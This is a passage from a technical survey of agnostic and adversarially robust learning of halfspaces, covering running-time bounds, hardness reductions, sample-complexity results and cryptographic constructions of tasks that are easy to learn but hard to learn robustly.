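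On clean data with a margin, the Perceptron finds a suitable halfspace in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/γ. On noisy data, under the parity assumption, no learner of any kind can achieve a constant α in time polynomial in these quantities. This follows from Daniely's hardness theorem, which still holds when the near-perfect halfspace has an ℓ∞ margin of one over some polynomial in d. Rescaling the points to Euclidean length 1 shrinks the margin by at most another factor of √d, so it remains one over a polynomial. Running time must therefore grow faster than any polynomial in at least one of the three quantities, and the algorithms below are designed to confine that growth to 1/γ.

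### Running times from 2000 to 2012

Shai Ben-David and Hans Simon gave the first algorithm for the noisy problem in 2000. It is proper and achieves α = 1 in time poly(d)·(1/ε)^Õ(1/γ²), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. They also proved that proper learning with α = 1 in time polynomial in all the parameters is NP-hard. They left open how the running time must depend on γ.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Karthik Sridharan reduced the exponent in 2009 and 2010 by letting the learner output a predictor that is not a halfspace. Their learner solves a convex optimization problem over a much larger set of features. Roughly, it fits a smooth function that rises from −1 to +1 across a strip of width γ, and polynomials of degree about 1/γ, up to logarithmic factors, can approximate such a function. This lowers the running time to poly(d/ε)·2^Õ(1/γ) but raises the number of examples to poly(1/ε)·2^Õ(1/γ).

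In 2012, Aharon Birnbaum and Shalev-Shwartz made the tradeoff between accuracy and time explicit. If the learner is allowed error α·OPT_γ + ε, the exponent in both the sample size and the running time drops from 1/γ to 1/(αγ). At γ = 0.01, allowing α = 10 reduces the exponent from 100 to 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. The Perceptron, at the far end of this tradeoff, runs in polynomial time even on noisy data but guarantees only α = 1/γ. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio had slightly improved that polynomial-time ratio in 2011, by a factor of about √log(1/γ). Birnbaum and Shalev-Shwartz asked whether a proper learner could match their running times.

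| Algorithm | Output | α | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and Simon, 2000 | halfspace | 1 | poly(d)·(1/ε)^Õ(1/γ²) |
| Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Sridharan, 2009–10 | any classifier | 1 | poly(d/ε)·2^Õ(1/γ) |
| Birnbaum and Shalev-Shwartz, 2012 | any classifier | any α ≥ 1 | poly(d/ε)·2^Õ(1/(αγ)) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2019 | halfspace | 1 + δ | poly(d/ε)·2^Õ(1/(δγ²)) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2019 | halfspace | large α | poly(d)·(1/ε)^Õ(1/(αγ)²) |

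Take γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and drop all constants and logarithms. The γ-dependent factor is 10^200 for the algorithm of 2000, about 10^30 for the proper algorithm of 2019 with constant δ, and about 1,000 for the improper algorithm of 2009. However, the number of examples the improper algorithm needs grows much faster as γ shrinks. At γ = 0.01, the 2019 algorithm needs about 10^8 examples, while the improper one needs 2^100, or about 10^30, times a polynomial in 1/ε.

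### The 2019 algorithm

Let w* be the unit vector whose γ-margin error is OPT_γ. Searching all directions in d dimensions would take time exponential in d, so Diakonikolas and colleagues look for a low-dimensional subspace that contains most of what matters about w*. They use the second-moment matrix M, the average of xxᵀ over the data. For a direction v, vᵀMv is the average squared score ⟨v, x⟩². Every point has norm at most 1, so the eigenvalues of M sum to at most 1, and only a few can be large.

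In a simple version of the idea, the learner ignores directions with tiny eigenvalues, since they barely affect the scores of most points. If it keeps only eigenvalues above εγ²/16, at most 16/(εγ²) dimensions remain, and the neglected part of w* adds at most ε/4 to the error, provided we ask for a margin of γ/2 instead of γ. Trying every vector on a fine grid in this subspace takes time 2^Õ(1/(εγ²)), up to a polynomial factor in d. This achieves α = 1, but the 1/ε in the exponent makes it slow when ε is small.

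The main algorithm removes it by building the weights w in rounds, each using only the points that the current w misclassifies. The goal is an error of at most (1 + δ)·OPT_γ + ε.

1. Start with w = 0, and collect the points that w fails to classify with margin γ/2.
2. Suppose their share exceeds (1 + δ)·OPT_γ. Then w* classifies at least a fraction δ/2 of the collected points with the full margin γ. On each of these, the scores of w* and w differ by at least γ/2.
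3. The missing part, w* − w, therefore has an average squared score of at least (δ/2)·(γ/2)² = δγ²/8 on the collected points. It follows that, for some k, the projection of w* − w onto the top k eigenvectors of these points' second-moment matrix has squared length at least kδγ²/8.
4. Guess k and this projection, add the projection to w, and return to step 1.

The algorithm does not know w*, so it guesses by trying every point on a fine grid, which has (1/(δγ))^O(k) points in k dimensions. Each correct guess reduces the squared distance between w and w* by at least kδγ²/8, and that squared distance starts at 1, so the values of k over all rounds sum to at most about 8/(δγ²). The grid sizes multiply across rounds, so their exponents add, and the whole search produces 2^Õ(1/(δγ²)) candidates, with neither d nor ε in the exponent. The learner then returns the candidate with the fewest γ/2-margin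 errors on the sample, whose size is of the optimal order 1/(ε²γ²).

With γ = 0.1 and δ = 1, which allows twice the optimal error, the budget is 800 dimensions. With δ = 0.01, it is 80,000. An exhaustive search of that size is infeasible. Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest that their algorithm may still outperform the improper ones for moderate γ because it needs only eigenvector computations and error counting rather than convex optimization, but the proved bounds do not show this. In 2020, Diakonikolas and colleagues gave a simpler algorithm that reduced the 1/δ in the exponent to log(1/δ).

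For large α they use another method, based on the average of f(x)·x, where f(x) is the label that w* assigns to x. The entries of this vector, called the Chow parameters, determine a halfspace uniquely among all two-valued functions. With a margin, a good approximation to them is enough to recover a halfspace with small error. They can be estimated by the average of y·x over the sample, but wrong labels can make this estimate inaccurate. If wrong labels cause a large error in some direction, at least one example must have a large component in that direction. The learner therefore tries all sequences of about 1/(αγ)² examples, up to a logarithmic factor, and corrects the estimate within the subspace each sequence spans. Once α is near 1/γ, the exponent in the running time no longer grows with 1/γ, apart from logarithmic factors, and the guarantee is close to the Perceptron's.

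### Why exact optimality costs more: cliques and margins

The 2019 algorithm approximates OPT_γ to within a factor of α = 1.01. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, if W[1] is not contained in randomized FPT, no proper learner with α = 1 runs in time f(1/γ)·poly(d, 1/ε), no matter how fast the function f grows. The proof reduces the problem of finding a k-clique, a set of k vertices that are all joined to one another, to a learning problem. The assumption about W[1] is standard, and it means that no randomized algorithm finds k-cliques in time g(k) times a fixed polynomial in the size of the graph, for any function g.

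Given a graph with N vertices, the reduction creates one weight wᵢ per vertex and an extra weight w₀ that serves as a unit of measurement. It then writes down labelled points that a halfspace classifies correctly only if it satisfies these conditions:

- w₀ is positive;
- wᵢ + wⱼ ≤ 1.1·w₀/√k for every pair of vertices with no edge between them;
- wᵢ ≥ 0.9·w₀/√k for every vertex.

Points of the first two kinds carry nearly all the probability. Each point of the third kind has probability only 0.01/N³, so a good halfspace will err on some of these before it errs on any of the others.

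If the graph has a k-clique, set w₀ = 1/√2, give each clique vertex the weight 1/√(2k), and give all other vertices 0. The weights then have Euclidean length 1. Two non-adjacent vertices cannot both be in the clique, so their weights sum to at most 1/√(2k), which is below the limit of 1.1/√(2k). The only mistakes are on the N − k vertices outside the clique.

Conversely, suppose some halfspace makes no more mistakes than that. It must satisfy all the heavy conditions and the vertex condition for at least k vertices. The weights of any two of these vertices sum to at least 1.8·w₀/√k. This exceeds the 1.1 limit for pairs not joined by an edge, so the k vertices form a clique.

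The length restriction limits the margin. When k equal weights share a squared length of 1/2, each is at most 1/√(2k). The conditions have to separate a selected vertex from an unselected one, so their slack can only be a fraction of that weight. Here the slack is a tenth of the weight, and scaling the points by 1/2 to fit them into the unit ball reduces the margin to 0.05/√(2k), or about 0.007 for k = 25.

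This reduction cannot rule out constant factors above 1. With 1,000 vertices and k = 25, the learner has to distinguish 975 mistakes on light points from 976, but a learner with α = 1.01 may make 984.

### The lower bound for constant factors, after the refutation of ETH

To cover every constant α, the reduction has to start from a constraint problem with a gap, meaning that either some assignment satisfies every constraint or every assignment violates most of them. The PCP theorem, a central result on the hardness of approximation, provides such problems, and strong versions of it keep their size close to that of an original 3-SAT formula with N variables. The ideal halfspace now has to encode an answer for about N constraints rather than k vertices, so by the same length argument its margin is about 1/√N, apart from lower-order factors.

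Suppose a proper learner had a γ-dependence of only 2^((1/γ)^1.99). Substituting 1/γ ≈ √N would give a 3-SAT algorithm running in time about 2^(N^0.995), which would contradict ETH. Diakonikolas and colleagues concluded that, assuming the randomized version of ETH, proper learning within any constant factor requires a γ-dependence of 2^((1/γ)^(2−o(1))), which almost matches that of their algorithm. The bound matters for margins between roughly 1/√d and 1/√log d. Above that range their algorithm is polynomial in d, and below it a direct search over halfspaces is faster for constant ε. With 10,000 coordinates, this range is from 0.01 to about 0.3.

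This theorem assumes ETH, which is false, so it no longer establishes anything as stated. The refutation looks secure, since Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports a self-contained 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, posted a month after the original proofs. But the reduction should work from the weaker assumption that no randomized algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(N^c) for any constant c below 1. OpenAI's algorithm does not contradict that assumption, because its exponent, N log log N/√log N, eventually exceeds N^c for every such c. According to the blog Computational Complexity, the algorithm is also far from running in time 2^(N^o(1)), which would give subexponential algorithms for all of NP.

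The refutation changes even less in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's own parameters that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store.

The clique result is less affected because it does not assume ETH, although ETH had been one reason to believe that finding k-cliques is hard in the required sense.

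If the weaker 3-SAT assumption holds, a proper learner cannot match the running time of an improper one for constant α, which also answers the question Birnbaum and Shalev-Shwartz had asked. Improper learners run in time 2^Õ(1/γ), while proper learners need about 2^(1/γ²), and the extra time comes from having to output a halfspace.

The remaining question for polynomial-time learners is how small α can be. Assuming only that NP-hard problems have no efficient randomized algorithms, Diakonikolas and colleagues rule out proper learners with α = (1/γ)^(1/polyloglog(1/γ)), which grows more slowly than any fixed power of 1/γ. Under the Sliding Scale Conjecture, which concerns how large a gap PCP constructions can achieve, they rule out α = (1/γ)^c for some small constant c. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the company's results as of 7 October, lists the Unique Games Conjecture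 among its 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science but has no entry for the Sliding Scale Conjecture. Diakonikolas and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time proper learner could achieve α = √(1/γ), well below the Perceptron's 1/γ.

### From 0-1 loss to robust loss

For all these learners, even a correctly labelled point counts as an error for the benchmark halfspace if it lies too close to the boundary, while the learner's own output only has to give the right label. A classifier could therefore meet the guarantee even if most of the points it labels correctly lie right next to its boundary, where an adversary could change its predictions.

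Diakonikolas and colleagues point out in Remark 1.3 that, after a change of constants, the bound α·OPT_γ + ε for their 2019 algorithms also holds for the output's 0.99γ-margin error. For a halfspace, this is the robust error under Euclidean perturbation of radius 0.99γ. In their 2020 paper, they call a learner ν-robust α-agnostic if its output has (1 − ν)γ-margin error at most α·OPT_γ + ε, so the 2019 algorithms satisfy this definition with ν = 0.01.

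The search depends on the small loss of radius. In step 2 above, the scores of w* and w had to differ by at least γ/2 on many points, because w* had margin γ and w had margin below γ/2. If w's margin is only known to be below 0.99γ, the guaranteed difference is γ/100, a fiftieth as large. The argument uses the square of this difference, so the dimension budget grows by a factor of 2,500. At the full radius γ, the guaranteed difference is zero and the argument fails. The 2020 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues has the same dependence, with 1/(ν²γ²) in the exponent.

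For a fixed ν, however, the factor is constant, so the order of the sample size does not change. The lower bounds also carry over, because a halfspace's standard error never exceeds its robust error, so any learner with the robust guarantee also has the standard one. Under Euclidean perturbation, a proper learner that already competes with OPT_γ can therefore make its output robust at a slightly smaller radius with only a constant-factor increase in the exponent.

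## How ℓ∞ perturbations raise the number of examples needed, 2018 to 2021

Euclidean perturbation raises the number of examples needed by a constant factor, but an early result suggested a much larger increase under ℓ∞ perturbation. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) described a distribution on which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, while a robust one needs about √d examples. Another paper from the same year proved that learning halfspaces robustly takes no more data than learning them ordinarily, which is compatible with the first result because the two measure different things.

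### Two Gaussian clouds

In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the point x is yθ plus noise. The vector θ is unknown and has Euclidean length √d, so a typical entry has size about 1. The noise in each coordinate is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a small constant times d^(1/4). For large d, the noise in any single coordinate is much larger than the signal, but the label can be recovered from all the coordinates together.

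In an example with a million coordinates, every entry of θ is +1 or −1 and σ = 16. The halfspace w = θ then gives new points an average score of 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of 16,000. An ℓ∞ perturbation of radius γ = 0.25 can lower each score by 250,000, so nearly all scores stay positive. A robust classifier therefore exists, and the question is how many examples a learner needs to find one.

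A natural learner sets w to the average of yx over the n examples, which equals θ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/√n in each coordinate. On a fresh point, the average score is about d, because the noise in w mostly cancels in the sum ⟨w, θ⟩. The standard deviation of the score is σ‖w‖₂, or about σ√d · √(1 + σ²/n). With a single example this is roughly σ²√d, or c²d if σ = c·d^(1/4). When c is small, the average score is many standard deviations above zero, so one example gives a very low classification error on unperturbed points.

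The adversary lowers the score by γ‖w‖₁, and here the noise does not cancel, because the ℓ1 norm adds up absolute values. When noise dominates, |wᵢ| averages about 0.8σ/√n, so the adversary can lower the score by about 0.8γσd/√n. To keep this below d, the learner needs n to exceed 0.64γ²σ², which is of order γ²√d. In the example with a million coordinates, the calculation gives these values, with scores in millions:

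| Examples | Average score | Standard deviation | Loss to the adversary | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 3.20 | 0.005% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.03 | nearly 0 | 64% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.74 | nearly 0 | below 0.001% |

Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for radii γ between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, this learner has robust error at most 1% with high probability once the number of examples n is at least a constant times γ²√d. At smaller radii, one example is still enough.

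They also prove a nearly matching lower bound. Suppose the entries of θ are independent standard Gaussians, σ is a suitable constant times d^(1/4), and n is at most a constant times γ²√d / log d. Then every learner, proper or improper, has expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, even with unlimited computing time. This is barely better than always predicting +1, which has robust error 1/2.

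In the proof, once the examples are given, a new positive point comes from a Gaussian centred at a vector m, and a new negative point comes from the same Gaussian centred at −m, where m is the learner's average multiplied by n/(σ² + n). If no entry of m exceeds γ in size, the adversary can shift positive points by −m and negative points by +m. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at 0, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The entries of m have a typical size of about √n/σ, and the largest of the d entries is about √(2 log d) times bigger, so the attack works as long as n is below the order of γ²σ²/log d.

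This attack uses one fixed shift per class and does not depend on the classifier. Schmidt and colleagues note that the same bound therefore holds if the adversary may only move the centres of the clouds between training and testing. The theorem is about how the number of examples needed grows with d, and its constants are weak. With the values in the table, the explicit bound γ²σ²/(8 log d) is only 0.14 examples, so it does not rule out any sample size.

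The log d in the lower bound comes from the largest entry of m. Against a Euclidean adversary of radius γ√d, only the length of m matters, so the same argument gives γ²√d without the logarithm. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, obtains the result in this form for simplified transformers that learn from labelled examples in their prompt. They need order √d examples for robust classification and one for standard classification. A Euclidean ball of radius γ√d contains the ℓ∞ cube of radius γ, so this adversary is stronger, but the upper bound of Schmidt and colleagues still covers it because the proof bounds ‖w‖₁ by √d‖w‖₂. The √d gap therefore also appears for Euclidean perturbations whose radius grows with √d.

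Most of the extra examples do not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, measure closeness to the boundary without labels and show that robust learning can need almost as few labels as ordinary learning if unlabelled data are plentiful. The Gaussian model makes this plausible because a classifier built from one labelled example is accurate enough to label the other points, and the learner can then average them.

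### Binary data and the experiments of 2018

In the second model of Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate of x is +1 or −1 and agrees with the corresponding entry of yθ with probability 1/2 + b, where b is about d^(−1/4). One example is again enough for a standard error of at most 1%, but learners that output a linear classifier need order γ²d / log d examples for low robust error at perturbation radius γ. When γ is close to b, this is about √d up to the logarithm. When γ exceeds 3b, every linear classifier has robust error of at least 1/6, however much data the learner has.

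If the classifier first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1, it undoes every perturbation of radius below 1, and one example is enough for robust error of at most 1%. Robust learning in this model therefore needs extra examples only when the classifier must be linear, whereas the Gaussian lower bound holds for classifiers of any form.

Schmidt and colleagues compared these predictions with neural networks on three image datasets. They used adversarial training, which searches for a damaging perturbation of each training image and trains the network on the result. The figures are records of their time:

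- On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in nearly pure black and white, the network reached about 90% robust accuracy, with little difference between training and test images.
- On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it reached 47% robust accuracy on test images, about 50 points below its robust accuracy on the training images. Its standard test accuracy was about 87%.
- On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, standard accuracy levelled off at a much smaller training set than robust accuracy did.

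Adding a rounding layer to the MNIST network greatly reduced the number of images it needed, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. This agrees with the binary model, since only the MNIST images are close to binary. The network overfitted on CIFAR-10, but this doesn't prove that every learner would need more data. The test also used a 20-step search for bad perturbations, which may miss some, so robust accuracy could be lower than measured.

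Chen and coauthors proved in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) that a larger training set can widen the performance gap between a robust model and a standard one.

### How the bound for linear classifiers depends on the norm

The Gaussian theorem concerns one family of distributions. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, looked for bounds that hold for linear classifiers on any data. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit noise. Each of the n examples gets a random sign sᵢ = ±1, and the complexity is the maximum of (1/n)·Σ sᵢf(xᵢ) over functions f in the class, averaged over the signs. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − τ, the true average loss of every function in the class exceeds its sample average by at most twice the complexity of the losses,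 plus a term of order √(log(1/τ)/n).

Let the weights satisfy ‖w‖_p ≤ W, let q be the dual exponent, so that 1/p + 1/q = 1, and write R for the complexity of the ordinary scores. Yin and colleagues prove that the complexity of the worst-case scores is at most

R + γW · d^(1/q) / √n,

and at least a constant fraction of this. The added term comes from the formula for the worst-case score, y⟨w, x⟩ − γ‖w‖₁. The random signs multiply the penalty γ‖w‖₁ by their sum, which is typically about √n in size. Dividing by n leaves γ‖w‖₁/√n, and the largest ℓ1 norm that the constraint allows is W·d^(1/q).

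The factor d^(1/q) is √d if the constraint is on the Euclidean norm of the weights. It is 1 if the constraint is on the ℓ1 norm, so the added term no longer depends on d. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) restates a 2020 generalization by Pranjal Awasthi and coauthors to perturbations in any ℓp norm. Its factor is also 1 when the perturbations and the constraint on the weights are both Euclidean.

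Whether the √d matters depends on how long the data points are. If every point has Euclidean length at most 1, then R is at most W/√n, and for a 784-pixel image with γ = 0.1 the added term is 2.8 times that bound. But if every coordinate is +1 or −1, each point has length √d and R is of order W√d/√n, so the adversary increases the complexity by only about a fraction γ.

The same issue affects one of the experiments. Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images at three resolutions (196, 784 and 3,136 pixels), keeping the Euclidean length of each image fixed. The gap between training and test robust error grew with the number of pixels, as the theory predicts. To keep the length fixed in the largest version, however, they replaced each pixel of value a with four pixels of value a/2, so the same γ was twice as large relative to the pixel values. In another experiment,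 a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the weights reduced the gap.

### Why log d is enough with an ℓ1 constraint

The ℓ1 constraint rules out no halfspaces, because the ℓ∞ margin is already measured with weights scaled to ‖w‖₁ = 1. If the coordinates lie in [−1, 1], about log d / (ε²ν²γ²) examples are then enough for robust agnostic learning. Diakonikolas and colleagues state this sample size in their 2020 paper and refer to standard margin bounds for the proof.

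1. Replace the error count by a continuous loss of the score y⟨w, x⟩. Let it be 1 for scores up to (1 − ν)γ and 0 for scores of γ or more, and let it fall in a straight line between them. Its average is at least the (1 − ν)γ-margin error and at most the γ-margin error. The slope of the line is 1/(νγ).
2. Bound the complexity of the scores. For fixed signs, the best w with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 puts all its weight on the coordinate j where |Σ sᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ| is largest. Each of these d sums is typically no larger than about √n, and the largest is on average at most √(2n log(2d)). After dividing by n, the complexity is at most √(2 log(2d)/n).
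3. Combine the two. Passing from the scores to the losses multiplies the complexity by at most the slope. The excess of the true average loss over the sample average is therefore at most (2/(νγ)) · √(2 log(2d)/n), plus the term for τ. Setting the first part equal to ε gives n = 8 log(2d) / (ε²ν²γ²).

A learner can therefore choose the halfspace with the smallest γ-margin error on the sample. With high probability, its true (1 − ν)γ-margin error is at most OPT_γ + ε, after adjusting constants. This argument gives no fast way to find that halfspace.

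Only step 2 changes under Euclidean perturbation. When points and weights have Euclidean length at most 1, the complexity is at most 1/√n, so the sample size no longer depends on log d. At the same margin, the known bounds for ℓ∞ and Euclidean perturbation differ only by a factor of log d. Robust learning also needs only modestly more examples than ordinary learning. A learner that competes with OPT_γ but only has to label points correctly can use a line that falls from 1 at score 0 to 0 at score γ. This line has slope 1/γ, so the robust guarantee increases the sample size by a factor of 1/ν².

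### Robust halfspaces have the same VC dimension

The margin bound becomes useless as γ or ν approaches zero. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) avoids this by extending the VC dimension to robust loss. It gives the classifier a third output near the boundary that counts as wrong whatever the true label. The adversarial VC dimension is then the size of the largest set of labelled points on which the class can produce every pattern of robust losses.

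The adversarial VC dimension of halfspaces with an offset is d + 1 under every ℓp perturbation of finite radius, the same as without an adversary. Halfspaces through the origin have ordinary VC dimension d, and an adversary cannot increase it. The argument for this starts with any d + 1 labelled points and ignores ties.

With ‖w‖₁ = 1, a point has zero robust loss when its score minus γ is positive. The d + 1 scores depend linearly on only d weights, so some fixed coefficients λᵢ, not all zero, make Σ λᵢ · scoreᵢ equal to 0 for every w. Changing all their signs if necessary, we can assume that the λᵢ add up to at least 0, so at least one of them is positive. Then

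Σ λᵢ (scoreᵢ − γ) = −γ Σ λᵢ ≤ 0.

If the points with positive λᵢ had loss 0 and the points with negative λᵢ had loss 1, the sum would be positive, so no halfspace can produce this pattern of losses. The argument works for any radius and any norm, since the norm only determines how we scale w.

Picking the halfspace with the fewest robust errors on the sample is therefore enough for agnostic learning. Cullina and colleagues prove that order (VC · log(VC/ε) + log(1/τ)) / ε² examples suffice, where VC is the adversarial dimension, and remark that a finer argument improves this bound. Apart from the log(VC/ε) factor, this is the ordinary agnostic rate. It has no factor of 1/ν because the learner competes at the full radius γ. Halfspaces are a favourable case, since they also construct classes whose adversarial VC dimension is arbitrarily larger or smaller than the ordinary one.

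With a million coordinates and γ = ν = 0.1, the margin bound replaces d with log(2d)/(ν²γ²), which is about 145,000 if we drop the constant 8. With 784 coordinates, the same expression is about 74,000, far more than 784, so the VC bound is much better.

### Why the results agree

The VC bound holds for every distribution, including the worst one, whereas Schmidt and colleagues fix a distribution on which ordinary learning is exceptionally cheap. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, these numbers of examples are enough:

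| Setting | Ordinary learning | Robust learning under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model, constant γ | 1 | √d |
| Any distribution, halfspaces | d/ε² | d/ε² |
| Any distribution, competing with OPT_γ | 1/(ε²γ²) | 1/(ε²ν²γ²) |

The √d examples needed in the Gaussian model are fewer than the d that the VC bound allows, so the two results do not conflict. The adversary raises the number of examples needed for this easy distribution, but not above the worst case for ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, draw the same contrast with the Gaussian result and prove that robustness raises the worst-case sample size by at most a constant factor for arbitrary classes too.

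In the Gaussian model, the margin bound correctly gives about √d examples for robust learning, but it gives the same number for ordinary learning, where one example is enough. Coordinates in this model reach sizes of about σ√(2 log d), so we have to divide the data by that amount to fit them into [−1, 1]. This reduces the margin of the halfspace θ, scaled to ‖θ‖₁ = 1, from about 1 to about 1/(σ√(2 log d)). One over the square of the margin is then of order σ² log d, which is √d up to the logarithm. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the standard Euclidean margin bound also doesn't distinguish robust from ordinary learning.

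Schmidt and colleagues left open whether the gap can exceed √d when a robust classifier exists. In 2021, Robi Bhattacharjee, Somesh Jha and Kamalika Chaudhuri found a larger gap on data that some halfspace classifies perfectly and robustly. For a large family of such distributions, the halfspace with the largest margin on the sample has an expected standard error of order 1/n, while every learner that outputs a halfspace has an expected robust error of at least order d/n. This factor of d is the largest the VC bound allows, up to logarithmic factors. The gap arises when the perturbation radius is close to the largest the data allow. If the radius is much smaller than the distance between the two classes, their algorithm also achieves a robust error of order 1/n.

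## Tasks that are easy to learn and hard to learn robustly, 2018 to 2021

Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that, in the worst case, robustness raises the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor. It can increase computing time far more, even on clean data. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers constructed tasks in which a fast algorithm can find an accurate classifier but no fast algorithm can find a robust one, even though a robust classifier exists and a modest sample is enough to identify it. The evidence for this hardness is either a lower bound for statistical query algorithms or a cryptographic assumption.

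Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) began this line of work in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* by asking why every known classifier was vulnerable to small perturbations. They listed four possible explanations: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm.

They gave a simple argument against the data explanation that works for any norm. Suppose a finite list of classifiers contains, for every distribution the task allows, one with robust error at most 1%. The learner picks the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the sample. The number of examples it needs to reach a robust error of 2% is proportional to the logarithm of the list's length, so a list of 2^d classifiers requires only on the order of d examples. But searching the list takes exponential time, and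 their main result is a task for which a broad family of algorithms cannot do much better.

### Hiding the robust signal in a few directions

The construction starts from two distributions on the real line, A and B, that match many of the standard Gaussian's moments (the averages of t, t², t³ and so on) but are concentrated on different values. In a small example, A takes the values −1 and 1 with probability 1/2 each, while B takes 0 with probability 2/3 and ±√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have the Gaussian's mean of 0, average square of 1 and average cube of 0, yet every value of A is at least 0.73 away from every value of B. Their moments first differ at the fourth power, whose average is 1 for A and 3 for B.

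In general, A uses m points, B uses m + 1, and both match at least the first m Gaussian moments. The points come from the zeros of consecutive Hermite polynomials, which keeps the gap between A's points and B's at order 1/√m or more. Bubeck and colleagues blur both distributions with a little Gaussian noise and build the task as follows:

1. Choose k perpendicular directions in d-dimensional space at random and keep them secret.
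2. For a negative point, draw the component along each secret direction from A. For a positive point, draw it from B. Draw all other components from a standard Gaussian.
3. Append one coordinate, which is 0 for negative points and a small number ρ for positive points.

The appended coordinate makes ordinary learning easy. A halfspace that thresholds this coordinate at ρ/2 makes no mistakes, and logistic regression finds a suitable halfspace quickly. But an adversary with a radius just above ρ can set the coordinate to 0 on every point, and then only the secret directions distinguish the classes.

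Anyone who knows the k secret directions can classify a point robustly by checking whether most of its components along them lie near A's points or B's. Typical points of opposite classes differ by at least order 1/√m in 80% of these directions, so they are at least order √(k/m) apart in Euclidean distance. The classifier tolerates perturbations of that order.

The directions are hard for a statistical query algorithm to find. A and B resemble the Gaussian so closely that any bounded function has almost the same average as on pure Gaussian data, for all but a tiny fraction of the possible sets of directions. A query that returns the Gaussian answer therefore rules out only that tiny fraction. Bubeck and colleagues prove that reaching a robust error of 1%, at any radius above ρ, takes 2^(d^c) queries for some constant c > 0. This holds even if the answers are exponentially precise, whereas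 an average over n real examples is precise only to about 1/√n.

The robust classifier tolerates any constant radius, and the radius can grow almost as fast as √log d if the lower bound is somewhat weaker. The proof cannot handle larger radii because different choices of secret directions must produce nearly uncorrelated data. This requires k·log m to stay below m·log d, up to constants, which limits the ratio k/m. With a million coordinates, √log d is below 4, while the points have length about 1,000.

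Bubeck and colleagues believed that the task is hard for all algorithms. They argued that the only known problems with both exponential statistical query bounds and fast algorithms involved linear equations over finite fields. That argument is weaker today because a related test, the low-degree method, fails on a natural problem about a hidden subspace. The method predicts that a problem is hard if low-degree polynomials of the data cannot solve it, but *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) shows that a fast algorithm solves this one and tolerates noise. According to *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026), such wrong predictions generally involve algebraic or lattice structure.

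### A secret key as the robust classifier

Cryptography can give evidence that no fast algorithm learns a task robustly. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from random bits. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses a generator with a trapdoor, a secret key that makes its output easy to distinguish from random bits.

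Their generator, due to Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub, works modulo N = pq, where p and q are large secret primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. It starts from a square modulo N, repeatedly takes the square root that is itself a square, and records whether each root is odd. With N = 77 and the starting value 4, the roots are 9, 25, 16 and 4, so the bits are 1, 1, 0, 0. Anyone who knows p and q can recompute the sequence. If someone without them could distinguish it from random bits, the quadratic residuosity assumption, a standard conjecture about recognizing squares modulo N, would be false.

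In the learning task, negative points are random bit strings, and positive points consist of a seed followed by the generator's output. An extra coordinate again reveals the label, but the adversary can erase it. The generated strings are so rare that almost every random string is far from all of them, so a robust classifier exists even if the adversary may flip a constant fraction of the bits. This corresponds to a Euclidean radius of order √d, far more than in the hidden-directions task. The task requires about as many examples as the key has bits, but a fast learner does barely better than guessing once the adversary erases the label coordinate. The 2019 conference version of *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* presents both tasks together.

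Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found a weakness in the second task. The trapdoor lets the classifier test whether a string came from the generator, but not repair a damaged string. The robust classifier therefore has to try every set of bits that the adversary might have flipped, about 10^23 sets for ten flips in 1,000 bits. As a result, an efficient robust classifier is known only for a constant number of flips, and doing better seems to depend on open questions in computational number theory.

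### What error-correcting codes add

An error-correcting code stores a message with enough redundancy to recover it after some bits have flipped. The simplest code repeats every bit three times and decodes by majority vote. Degwekar and colleagues use a better code, which recovers the message even if an adversary flips an eighth of the encoded bits.

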